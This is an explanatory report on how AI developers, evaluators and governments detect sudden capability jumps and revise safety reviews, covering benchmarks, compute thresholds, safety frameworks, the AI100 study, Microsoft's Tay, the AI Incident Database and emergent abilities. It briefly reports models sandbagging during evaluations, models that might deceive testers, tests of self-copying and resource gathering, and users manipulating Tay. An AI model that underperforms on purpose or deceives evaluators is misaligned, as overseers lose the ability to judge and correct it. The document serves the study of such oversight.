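# How organisations track sudden advances in AI and revise their safety reviews

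## Capability jumps and safety reviews

A capability jump is an advance in artificial intelligence (AI) that is clearly larger than expected from the earlier trend on the same measure. A safety review is the procedure an organisation uses to decide whether it may train an AI system further, let its own staff use it, or release it to others. Every review relies on assumptions about what the newest systems can do, and a jump can make those assumptions false before the next review. Companies that build AI, outside bodies that test it and governments that regulate it therefore run permanent programmes to measure progress. They also change their reviews when a test or a release goes wrong.

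### Models, tests and thresholds

Most AI models today are computer programs that learned their behaviour from data. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can then adapt them to many kinds of work. The best known are the language models behind chatbots. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "frontier models" for the most capable foundation models at a given time. Which models qualify changes quickly, and newer models have since overtaken the report's examples from March 2025, which included OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1.

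Legislators set thresholds for training computation because a developer can check them before training begins. *California SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for AI developers, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. In the European Union, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Computation is easy to add up but only loosely tied to ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, points out that developers can now make a model more capable by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer. A threshold for training computation does not account for that gain.

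Researchers measure a model's ability with benchmarks, which are standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks. Benchmarks let them compare one model with another and this year's models with last year's, but become less useful as models improve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 answered about 44% of the questions correctly on a widely used exam called Massive Multitask Language Understanding in 2020, and that several models exceeded 86% by 2024. Human experts score around 90%. Once most strong models score near the top, the benchmark is "saturated", and a large advance in ability looks much like a small one.

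A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from how it usually behaves. It may be a benchmark or an experiment with human participants. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the range. In the least demanding evaluations, which take days, testers run automated benchmarks and compare the new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe enough. In more searching tests, they check whether the model can supply a particular skill that experts think novices lack and would need to cause serious harm, such as the laboratory technique for making a biological weapon. The most realistic evaluations simulate much of the dangerous task with harmless substitutes. Some novices attempt it with the model's help and others without, and the testers compare their success rates.

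A poor result on any of these is weaker evidence than a good one. The testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, and Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models performed below their ability during evaluations, which is called sandbagging. Good results can also mislead, because a multiple-choice format sometimes lets a model find the right answer by a shortcut.

Companies use capability thresholds to turn test results into rules. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a company requires stronger safeguards. One typical threshold is the ability to give significant help to a person with basic technical training who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. Several companies publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are sets of rules that link thresholds to tests, safeguards and decisions. The Frontier Model Forum's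 *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common kind, but ability as only an indirect proxy for risk. The harm a model does also depends on who can use it, what safeguards it has and what its users could do without it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how far capability tests can guide decisions about risk as one of the field's unanswered questions.

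The safety review puts these pieces together and ends in a decision. A company has reason to review a model before anyone outside can use it. A model that acts on its own initiative, or deceives the people testing it, could cause trouble inside the company, and a capable thief could steal the model during training. The review of some other dangers could safely wait, since misuse by people with few resources becomes a serious concern only after a wide release.

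### What counts as a jump

Suppose that the best score on some test has been doubling every six months and stands at 4 in January. The trend predicts 8 in July and 16 the following January. If a model released in July scores 16, it has arrived six months ahead of trend. If it scores 10, the trend would have reached that level about two months later, in early September. The general rule, for any measure that grows by steady doubling, is

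lead = doubling time × log₂(actual score ÷ predicted score),

which gives 6 × log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 6 months for the first model and 6 × log₂(10 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.9 months for the second.

The two-month lead may be noise. If repeated runs of the test give results up to a fifth higher or lower, the model that scored 10 might really be an 8, which is exactly on trend. The model that scored 16 would still be about four months ahead at the bottom of its range. The trend line is also uncertain. If the true doubling time is five months, the prediction for July rises to about 9.2, which cuts the first model's lead to under three weeks and the second's to four months. Only the larger lead remains substantial in both cases, which is roughly what "clearly larger" means in the definition of a jump.

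Saturation can hide a real jump. If the test in the example had a top score of 12, the stronger model could not have scored higher, and its six-month lead would have looked like three and a half months.

Real measures, such as the length of task a model can complete or an index that combines many benchmarks, bring the same difficulties on a larger scale. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks of hacking skill into one index. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both models were probably ahead of trend, but the evidence for a jump is much stronger for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that its advance was clear in exploiting known software flaws but much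 less clear in finding new ones.

Extrapolation assumes that progress will continue as before, so it cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also notes. Organisations can use a trend to spot a departure from it once a model exists, preferably before many people have access to the model.

### The cycle and its two failures

Organisations that track sudden advances in AI follow a cycle. They measure what a system can do, compare the result with a trend or a threshold, decide what to do, observe what happens when the system is used, and then revise both the measures and the rules.

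Measurement can start while a model is still in training. Some developers run quick automated tests, which the Frontier Model Forum calls leading indicators, and compare the results with the pattern of earlier generations. A sharp rise prompts fuller testing. A surprisingly low score may also do so, because the test may be broken or the model may be deliberately underperforming. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, agree to run such lighter tests at set trigger points, which they may define by elapsed time, training computation or stage of development.

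Comparing a model with a trend can raise an alarm when comparing it with a threshold does not, and vice versa. A model may improve much faster than the trend predicted and still be far below any dangerous level. The company does not have to change anything immediately, but it has less time to prepare than it thought. Steady, predictable progress will also carry some model over a threshold without any jump. Google tries to connect the two comparisons in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones, in case a model improves fast enough to cross a main threshold before the next full assessment, and it may test more often if the pace of progress reduces that margin.

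The Frontier Model Forum describes an arrangement in which the team that runs the tests is separate from the executives who decide whether to proceed, so that testers do not work directly under the pressure of a launch date. The executives need enough authority to stop training or a release, and they take formal responsibility for any remaining risk.

The cycle includes observing AI systems in use because tests before release miss some problems. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so a company that checked only benchmarks would have missed the problem. Some problems found after release are incidents, which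 are events in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its operators had allowed. Incidents can also happen before release, during testing or use by staff.

The cycle fails in two ways. The first is that nobody notices the advance in time. The benchmark may be saturated, the testers may not have run the right test, or the organisation may not have assigned the task to anyone. When the Commission published the European code, the independent experts who had chaired its drafting reported the last of these problems at the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most advanced models under the AI Act. They wrote that the Office's staff were excellent but few, and that constant urgent deadlines meant it was "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development and work out the implications for the Office. They asked for a dedicated foresight unit.

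The other failure occurs when people notice the advance but nobody with authority acts. The Frontier Model Forum warns of diffuse responsibility, where several teams each hold part of a decision and none is accountable for all of it. Governments have a slower version of this problem, since the best models improve from month to month while major legislation usually takes years. More testing does not solve the problem, because an organisation can measure an advance well and still have no one with the authority to stop a release.

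Inaction is not always a failure. Officials face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in rules that do not work and waiting for firm evidence may leave the public exposed. If someone with the power to act examines a test result, finds it too weak and records the reasons, they have made a decision, though perhaps a wrong one. Inaction is a failure when the result never reaches such a person, or when that person does not have to respond to it.

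Companies know their own training data and internal test results, while external evaluators, who test models or check companies' claims, often see only part of that evidence. Companies can also lose customers to rivals when they delay a release. Governments must weigh the harm a needless rule would do against the harm of acting too late. People who would be harmed by a model without sharing the profits may refuse a risk that a company considers small.

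### Scheduled revision and revision after failure

Revision, the last step of the cycle, happens either on a schedule or after a failure. Scheduled revision takes place at a set interval, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Revision after failure follows an incident, a missed advance or a breach of the organisation's own rules. It should begin with a post-incident review, an investigation of why the event happened and why the existing checks did not prevent it.

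Organisations usually review their safety frameworks once a year. Meta promises to review its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* at least annually, and California requires large developers to do the same with their own frameworks. California has also ordered its Department of Technology to reconsider the legal definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 2027. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its own adherence to it, has become seriously inadequate. The European code has a similar rule, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

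Whether annual review is frequent enough depends on how fast AI capabilities advance. In the invented example, the best score quadruples between annual reviews. It would rise sixteenfold over the two-year cycle that the European chairs suggested for the code itself, though they also wanted room for emergency updates in rare cases. Google has updated its framework more often than its minimum requires. The framework dates from May 2024, and new versions followed in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, roughly seven to nine months apart.

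Revisions can loosen rules as well as tighten them. Google may move an alert threshold after a model crosses it, if the company concludes that the risk is acceptable and the main threshold is still distant. This can be sensible, since the company may have set the original threshold with little evidence, but outsiders may struggle to tell it apart from a change made to suit a product. Published reasons help them judge. California gives a large developer 30 days to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, and signatories of the European code keep a changelog that explains how and why they changed theirs. Sometimes the metric itself needs replacing, and Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to be ready to do so.

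Scheduled reviews lead people to re-examine rules that have gone out of date, including rules that no accident has yet exposed. An incident gives them a specific flaw to fix, and often the urgency to fix it, but only if someone notices the incident and can reconstruct it. Bommasani and colleagues argue for systems to report harms because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent all of them. By the time a harm is reported, however, it may be too late to establish the causes. The European code notes that the relevant information is often scattered, and that some of it may be lost or overwritten before a company learns of a serious incident. Signatories therefore accept that they need to keep records of this information before any incident occurs.

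## 2009 to 2022: standing expert studies and early records of failure

A standing study is a permanent body that repeats an assessment at set intervals, using the same questions or methods. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University has the longest planned run of these studies. It grew out of a one-year panel of researchers.

### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, set up that panel in 2008 while he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. Horvitz (2014) recalls in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the members worked in three groups. One considered near-term opportunities and concerns, another more speculative long-term outcomes, and the third focused on the legal and ethical problems of machines that perceive,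 learn, reason and act. Most members were AI experts, but scholars of cognitive science, philosophy and law also took part. In February 2009 the groups met for three days at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California.

Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University, who co-chaired the panel, summarised the discussions in a short report that August. The participants were optimistic overall about what AI would do for people. Most doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves far beyond human ability, or that people would lose control of AI systems on a large scale. They still recommended more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, so that designers would meet fewer unpleasant surprises. They also wanted scientists to explain to the public why the radical outcomes seemed unlikely.

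The panel also considered narrower issues, including early attempts to give machines formal rules of safe behaviour and how liability law would cope with the actions of autonomous systems. It warned of "criminal AI", meaning malicious software that could get into people's data and work out where they were and what they intended to do. It gave no dates for these concerns, so they cannot be scored as forecasts. But the general worry was sound. In November 2026 an AI100 panel listed cybersecurity as a major area of risk from the abuse of AI, although by then much of the concern was about AI systems that find and exploit flaws in software, a different skill from drawing inferences about a victim.

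### How the One Hundred Year Study works

Horvitz concluded that a single meeting could not settle many of the questions the panel had raised. In early 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme to Stanford because he thought a university would be the most stable host. Stanford accepted in June. His 2014 memo describes how the programme would run.

A standing committee with rotating membership oversees the study, so that it does not depend on any one generation of researchers. A faculty director at Stanford handles the administration. Every five years the committee recruits a separate study panel and may give it terms of reference. The panel spends about a year assessing how AI has advanced and affected society, then presents its conclusions and recommendations in public. The committee brings the report to the people and organisations it concerns and remains available for discussion between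 reports. Horvitz planned a public digital archive at Stanford for the reports, the deliberations and related material, so that later panels could look up what earlier ones had thought and why.

The memo suggests eighteen topics, from privacy and warfare to the philosophy of mind. The first, "Technical trends and surprises", is the most relevant to capability jumps. Horvitz wanted panels to consider which technical advances might surprise them and how well researchers had predicted AI's progress in the past. The second question is more unusual, because experts often publish forecasts about AI but seldom belong to an institution that will still exist to check those forecasts ten or twenty years later.

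Horvitz expected the harm from slow adoption of useful AI, in hospitals for example, to continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced about the technology, and he did not design the study mainly as an alarm. He still included loss of control among the topics, and argued that researchers should address public anxiety about it even if that anxiety proved unwarranted. A study might show that the feared outcome was not feasible, or suggest how to make it less likely.

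When the project began in late 2014, the committee's members thought they had several years to shape it before they needed a panel. Within months they saw that AI was entering daily life too quickly for that, and they shortened the schedule. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin agreed to chair a panel of seventeen, which started work in the autumn of 2015 and published its report in September 2016. Because of the haste, the panel was less varied in geography and academic field than the committee had wanted.

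The committee prepared the second report differently, first commissioning two workshops, one on AI in care work and the other on the use of AI predictions in practice. According to AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* (2021), the workshops brought academics together with caregivers, start-ups and people who had built AI systems for high-stakes uses and knew what it took to maintain them. Michael Littman of Brown University chaired the panel that wrote the report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, published in September 2021.

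The 2021 panel also answered a list of standing questions instead of writing on a theme. AI100 now describes its method as having a new panel return to the same questions every five years, which makes the reports easier to compare. The 2016 panel had written about life in a typical North American city in 2030. It left out military uses of AI because they did not fit that theme, so its report contains no military forecast to check. Horvitz had put warfare on his list in 2014, and the 2026 panel described military AI as a transformative force in active conflicts.

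### How the expectations fared

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), by Stone, Brooks and colleagues, made its clearest forecast about cars. It said that autonomous transportation would "soon be commonplace", and that by 2030 self-driving vehicles were likely to transform how people and packages moved around a typical North American city. People would own fewer cars and live further from work, and traffic jams would become obsolete. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, and later expanded to other American cities. The report was right that the technology would work well enough to carry paying passengers without a driver, but too optimistic about how quickly cities would change. In late 2026 most people in North American cities still drive themselves and get stuck in traffic, and the more dramatic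 parts of the forecast look very unlikely to come true by 2030.

The same panel was too cautious about general-purpose AI. Stone and colleagues correctly observed that AI systems in 2016 were specialised, and that each application typically took years of research and "careful, unique construction". The panel then set out separate expectations up to 2030 for transport, healthcare, education and five other areas, which makes sense if progress in one area does little for the others. More than two years after the report, leaders of the project still called general-purpose AI science fiction. Less than two years after that, in 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a single language model that could translate, summarise, answer questions and write simple computer code from instructions or a few examples. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, who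 chaired the third AI100 panel, as saying that general-purpose AI tools had become "an everyday reality, used by millions of people".

The first panel's view of danger is harder to judge. Its members found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They thought it unlikely that anyone would soon develop machines with long-term goals of their own, and doubted that superhuman robots were even possible. AI did not become a threat to humankind in the years immediately after 2016, so the forecast holds as a claim about "imminent" danger. Its reassuring tone now seems less justified. The third panel concluded that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction" were now emerging, according to Smith's (2026) summary in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*.

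The 2021 panel had much better evidence than the first, since GPT-3 had been available for more than a year. It named disinformation among the most pressing dangers of AI, and this expectation has held up. Five years later its successors judged that AI-generated images, audio and video had ended a century-old assumption that recordings can generally be trusted as evidence. The 2021 panel did worse on the pace of progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, fourteen months after the report, and many millions of people were using it within a few months. Wooldridge returned to the 2021 predictions in a talk at Stanford in November 2026. The university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which houses the study, announced the talk in *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026). One of his subjects was why the field's insiders had underestimated how much the transformer, the neural network design behind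 today's language models, would improve with scaling. Scaling means using ever more computing power and data to build a model.

The panels' methods may be part of the answer. The 2016 panel gave little weight to opinions it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, because it wanted a sober assessment from people close to the research. This approach can avoid a good deal of hype, but people who expect a capability jump before it happens will usually look like extremists to their colleagues. A panel that sets their views aside will be right in most periods, but not in those that matter most for safety reviews. A panel could keep the advantages of a moderate consensus and still record the outlying forecasts with rough probabilities, which would also give the next panel more exact forecasts to check.

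The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Wooldridge's twelve-member panel answered twelve standing questions and compared developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments. The panel concluded that few people had foreseen, even five years earlier, where AI would be by 2026, and that if the pace continued, the next five years would probably be just as surprising.

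The panel still made its own forecasts. It wrote that scaling was running short of new high-quality data and that the computing power for the most advanced models had become too expensive. It expected the next phase to depend more on better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. The 2031 panel will be able to check these forecasts, and it has some reason to be wary of them because the previous forecast about scaling by people in the field was too low.

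### Five years between reports

One objection to AI100 is that five years between reports is far too long. A test score that doubles every six months, as in the earlier invented example, would rise about a thousandfold (2¹⁰ = 1,024) in that time. If a panel publishes just before a jump, AI100 will not describe it for nearly five years, which is roughly what happened with ChatGPT. Constantin also quotes the 2026 panel's warning to readers: "This report will be out of date by the time you read it."

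Horvitz built the study for reflection. A company deciding whether to release a model next week needs test results from this week, which a panel of professors working for a year could not provide. But members of a slow study have time to consider effects on law, work and trust that take years to appear, and to examine forecasts after enough time has passed to judge them. The 2026 panel needed five years of hindsight to see that the field's insiders had underestimated scaling.

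This is a good defence of the study as scholarship, but a weaker one for the other aim in Horvitz's memo, to offer "proactive guidance". People can act early on guidance only if it reaches them before they decide, and the memo relied on the standing committee to keep up discussion between reports. Some of this guidance did reach governments. Stone spoke at the event where Finland's prime minister announced a national AI strategy in February 2017. But the committee has no authority over any company or regulator, so it cannot require anyone to respond when its panel identifies a surprise.

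AI100 also gave rise to a faster publication, the AI Index, which collects data each year on AI research, performance, investment and policy. The Index is now a separate initiative at the same institute, Stanford HAI, which published the ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, in 2026. The two projects complement each other fairly well, since the Index can show each year how the figures have changed and an AI100 panel can later consider what the changes meant. Governments now also have a broader annual assessment in the evidence reviews that Bengio and colleagues published in January 2025 and February 2026. None of these publications is quick enough to warn of a sudden advance within weeks.

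### Tay

While expert panels assessed what AI might do in general, companies were starting to learn from the failures of particular products. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and two messaging services. The company had designed it to talk like a young American and aimed it at people aged 18 to 24. Tay adapted to what users wrote, and some users tried to make it offensive by feeding it racist and sexist remarks. Many of them also found that it would repeat sentences on request. Tay was soon praising Hitler and insulting women, and Microsoft took it offline after about sixteen hours.

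Two days after the launch Peter Lee, then a vice-president at Microsoft Research, published an apology and a short explanation, *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He wrote that the company had built filters, studied how varied groups of users reacted and tested Tay under stress. It had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had made a "critical oversight" about one coordinated attack. Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce already had about 40 million users, and its success had led the company to wonder how a similar system would do in a very different culture. Tay's success depended on Twitter's users as much as on the software, and Microsoft could not have learned much from tests with cooperative volunteers about people who were trying to cause trouble.

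Lee promised that Microsoft would fix the specific weakness the attackers had used, bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent, and do what it could to limit technical exploits in future systems. He cautioned, however, that developers could not predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public. A week after the launch, Tay briefly returned and flooded its followers with repetitive messages. Microsoft said it had switched the bot on by accident during testing, and took it down again.

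Lee's account was prompt and frank about responsibility, but it lacked detail. He did not say what the weakness was, so developers elsewhere could not check their own systems for it. He also said little about who had approved the launch or what evidence Microsoft would require before the next one. The accidental return suggests that the company had not yet secured the simplest safeguard, keeping a withdrawn system offline.

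Other developers later had similar trouble. In December 2020 the South Korean company Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman. It suspended the service about three weeks later, after the bot made hateful remarks about minorities and users complained that the company had trained it on private conversations. The causes were only partly the same as in Tay's case, since much of the problem came from the data Scatter Lab had used before the launch. But anyone who had studied Tay would have known to test how a friendly chatbot responds when users steer it towards hateful subjects.

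### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, thought companies were repeating such mistakes because nobody kept a shared record of them. His paper *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) presented the AI Incident Database, a public collection he had developed with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups. The database, which lists Tay as incident number 6, already held more than 1,000 reports.

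McGregor took aviation as his model. Air-safety investigators distinguish an accident, in which people die or suffer serious injury or an aircraft suffers substantial damage, from an incident, which raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns a crew member. Investigators study both because a near miss can reveal the same flaw as a crash, with far less harm. They combine flight records with expert inquiry into the machinery and the people, and regulators and manufacturers use the results to change designs and training. McGregor pointed out that deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970, and he credited part of the decline to this practice.

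McGregor could not copy aviation's definitions, because experts disagree about which programs count as AI and about when a program has caused a harm, whereas everyone agrees on what an aeroplane is. He therefore let the editors develop their rules as new cases came in. The definition they later settled on covers an alleged event in which an AI system is implicated in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Because the event need only be alleged, the editors can record a case while the facts are still in dispute, without proving that the system caused the harm. Incident counts therefore include unproven accusations. Unlike the definition of an incident given earlier, this one includes unproven cases, but it excludes systems that exceed their operators' permission without causing harm or near harm.

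Anyone can submit a case through a form on the database's website, usually by giving a link to a published article and its title, author and date. Editors then decide whether the case qualifies, and whether it is a new incident or another report of one already in the collection. An incident can have many reports, since witnesses, companies and journalists often give different accounts. An engineer planning a new product can search the full text for failures of similar systems. In 2022 McGregor and others set up a separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, to run the database.

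The database's main weakness is that most of its material comes from the press. Journalists tend to hear about failures that happen in public and harm somebody identifiable, and they prefer stories that readers will easily understand, such as one about an offensive chatbot. They may never hear about a model that gives slightly worse loan terms to thousands of people, or about a near miss inside a company, which is the kind of event that aviation investigators value. Editors who work mainly in English will also miss cases outside the English-speaking world.

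These gaps make it risky to read trends from the totals. The number of incidents in the database is roughly

recorded incidents = uses of AI × failures per use × share of failures that someone reports and submits.

Suppose people use AI three times as much, each use becomes half as likely to go wrong, and growing public interest doubles the share of failures that reach the database. The count then triples (3 × ½ × 2), although the systems have become safer per use. The count can also stay steady while systems become more dangerous, if journalists lose interest. The database is therefore much better evidence that a type of failure is possible than of how often it occurs.

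Press reports also rarely contain enough information to establish a cause. A journalist can describe what a chatbot wrote, but usually cannot see its training data, its test results or the discussions that led to its release. The database's editors can only ask for such records, which aviation investigators can demand by law. In 2020, AI developers had no general legal duty to report incidents. A shared list can therefore help a company avoid a known mistake, but most of the detailed lessons stay with the developer.

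### OpenAI's lessons from deployment

A developer with many customers can see far more of how its model is used than a newspaper reader can. In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer GPT-3 through an interface that sent every request through the company's own computers. This let OpenAI watch for misuse and cut off customers, which it could not have done if people had downloaded the model. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published in March 2022 by Miles Brundage and several colleagues at OpenAI, describes what they had learned.

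Before release, the company had worried especially about disinformation. In 2019 it had delayed the full version of GPT-2, an earlier model, partly because it feared people would use it to produce misleading news. It built its rules and detection systems for GPT-3 around dangers that research had suggested, such as deceptive political content. For Codex, a related model that writes code, it worried about malicious software.

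Brundage and colleagues reported that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than influence operations. OpenAI had not thought of some of these uses, and had thought of others but not expected them to be so common. The examples they gave were spam that promoted dubious medical products and users who role-played racist fantasies. Neither had featured as prominently as disinformation in the company's early risk assessments, and OpenAI changed its detection work to match the cases it was seeing.

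OpenAI also found that it could not learn enough about harmful output from existing tests. It developed new measures of toxic language and built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect hate speech, harassment, violence and other content that broke its rules. It then used the classifiers to filter unwanted material out of its training data, and the new measures to check the effect. A problem that OpenAI found while its models were in use therefore changed how it built later ones. Microsoft's public account of Tay had not shown a change of this kind.

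Brundage and colleagues described OpenAI's staged release procedure. The company analysed the risks before deployment and started with a small group of users. It tested riskier uses, such as generating long texts, with a few customers before allowing them more widely. It reviewed what customers planned to build, limited how much they could use the model, monitored that use and reviewed past misuse in detail. Compared with Tay's launch, this gave the company a chance to discover a mistake while few people could exploit it. However, OpenAI had designed the procedure itself and could change it when it liked, and a company that earns money from deployment has an interest in concluding that deployment is the best way to learn.

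OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected. Spam for miracle cures is fairly easy to recognise, but a competent propagandist tries to produce text that looks like ordinary opinion, and may post it on sites that OpenAI does not monitor. The evidence from 2022 therefore shows that the company had overlooked some common kinds of abuse, but it is much weaker evidence that disinformation was rare. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted five covert influence operations, linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models. It judged that none had gained much of an audience through its services.

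## 2022 to 2025: company thresholds and testing schedules

OpenAI's customers had used GPT-3 in ways the company did not expect. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic and Google described another kind of surprise, which can occur before a model is released. As language models get larger, their overall error falls predictably, but a particular skill may appear abruptly in one model when all the smaller ones lacked it. A safety review that relies on the previous model's test results could miss such a skill. From 2023 the leading companies published schedules for testing new models and rules for responding to the results.

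### Smooth error and abrupt skills

Developers begin by training a language model to predict text. The model's average error at this task is its pretraining loss, which falls smoothly as the developer uses more computation. The relation is roughly a power law:

loss ≈ a × C^(−b)

Here C is the training computation, and researchers estimate the constants a and b from smaller models. Researchers at OpenAI put b at about 0.05 in 2020. At that value, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89.

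In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic contrasted this regularity with performance on particular tasks. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got about 8% right, and the full version, with 175 billion, about 80%. The loss curve did not indicate where that change would occur. Ganguli and colleagues thought this combination was awkward because predictable gains encourage companies to build larger models quickly, while unpredictable skills make it hard to foresee what will happen when those models are released.

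A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named such skills in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody can predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a four-option multiple-choice exam, for example, every model up to a certain size might score about 25%, the same as guessing, and the next one 50%. Wei and colleagues asked whether even larger models would gain more such abilities, and safety teams worried that some of these might be dangerous.

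### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. *Brain in a Vat* (2023), a paper on the limits of language models, expresses their argument with a score of the form xⁿ, which can rise sharply while the underlying accuracy, x, improves steadily. The effect looks more dramatic if researchers have tested only a few models.

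Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model must get every step right. If its errors are independent, its chance of success is its accuracy per step raised to the twentieth power.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 85% | 17 | 4% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

When a model's accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95% on a 20-step task, the average number of correct steps rises modestly from 16 to 19, but the share of tasks completed rises from about 1% to about 36%. A small test exaggerates the contrast. On a test of 50 such tasks, the weaker model has a 56% chance of completing none, so it will often seem to lack the skill altogether.

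Schaeffer and colleagues also searched BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language tasks, and found no emergent abilities under most of its scoring rules. They then made image-recognition networks appear to gain skills suddenly, just by choosing a suitable way to score them.

Other researchers have found jumps that persist when the scoring rule changes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes that the abilities "evaporate" and lists tasks where discontinuities remain, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. It also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues searched BIG-Bench. They used a demanding test that counted an ability as emergent only if the gap between the best and worst scores was about 100 times the median difference.

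Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. They concluded that some abilities appear only once the loss falls to a certain level, even when researchers use continuous scores, which give partial credit. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the choice of score depends partly on what counts as mastering a task. For example, a pupil who gets most of the digits in a sum right would earn partial credit on a continuous score, though the answer is still wrong.

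*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. Scoring rules clearly produce some of the jumps, but nobody has shown that they produce all of them.

The dispute matters less to someone who must decide whether to release a model. If an attack needs 20 correct steps, the all-or-nothing score measures the danger, because the attacker has to complete every step. At 80% accuracy per step, the model would complete the attack about 1.15% of the time. If the company next tested it at 95% accuracy, the success rate would be about 31 times as high, even if the underlying skill had grown smoothly. Even the lower rate may not be reassuring, because an attacker who can recognise a failure and start again would have a 69% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

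Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is still useful for forecasting. A company that measures accuracy on each step can see progress while the model still rarely completes the whole task. But its staff have to know which steps matter, and the simple formula no longer holds if the model can notice and correct its own mistakes. Testing whole tasks frequently requires fewer assumptions.

### The first three frameworks

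Some companies already had reviews for dangerous skills. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. In an update for the UK's AI safety summit, OpenAI (2023) described how the board had reviewed GPT-4, the first model that needed its approval. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources, and found them ineffective at both. The board reviewed releases, but not the earlier decision to train a model.

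In 2023, the centre's evaluation team, which later became the independent evaluator METR, proposed a broader approach based on safety frameworks that would require a company to test regularly and to stop if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve companies with such frameworks.

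All three companies timed their tests partly by effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a developer doubles its computation and finds methods that make each unit twice as productive, effective compute grows fourfold. Google estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. The first versions of the frameworks used the measure differently.

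| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to test again | After every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | As often as needed, including after any rise of more than twofold or a major algorithmic breakthrough | After every sixfold rise, and every three months of fine-tuning |
| Margin below the threshold | Sixfold in effective compute | No fixed number; the company relies on forecasts | Sixfold in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning |
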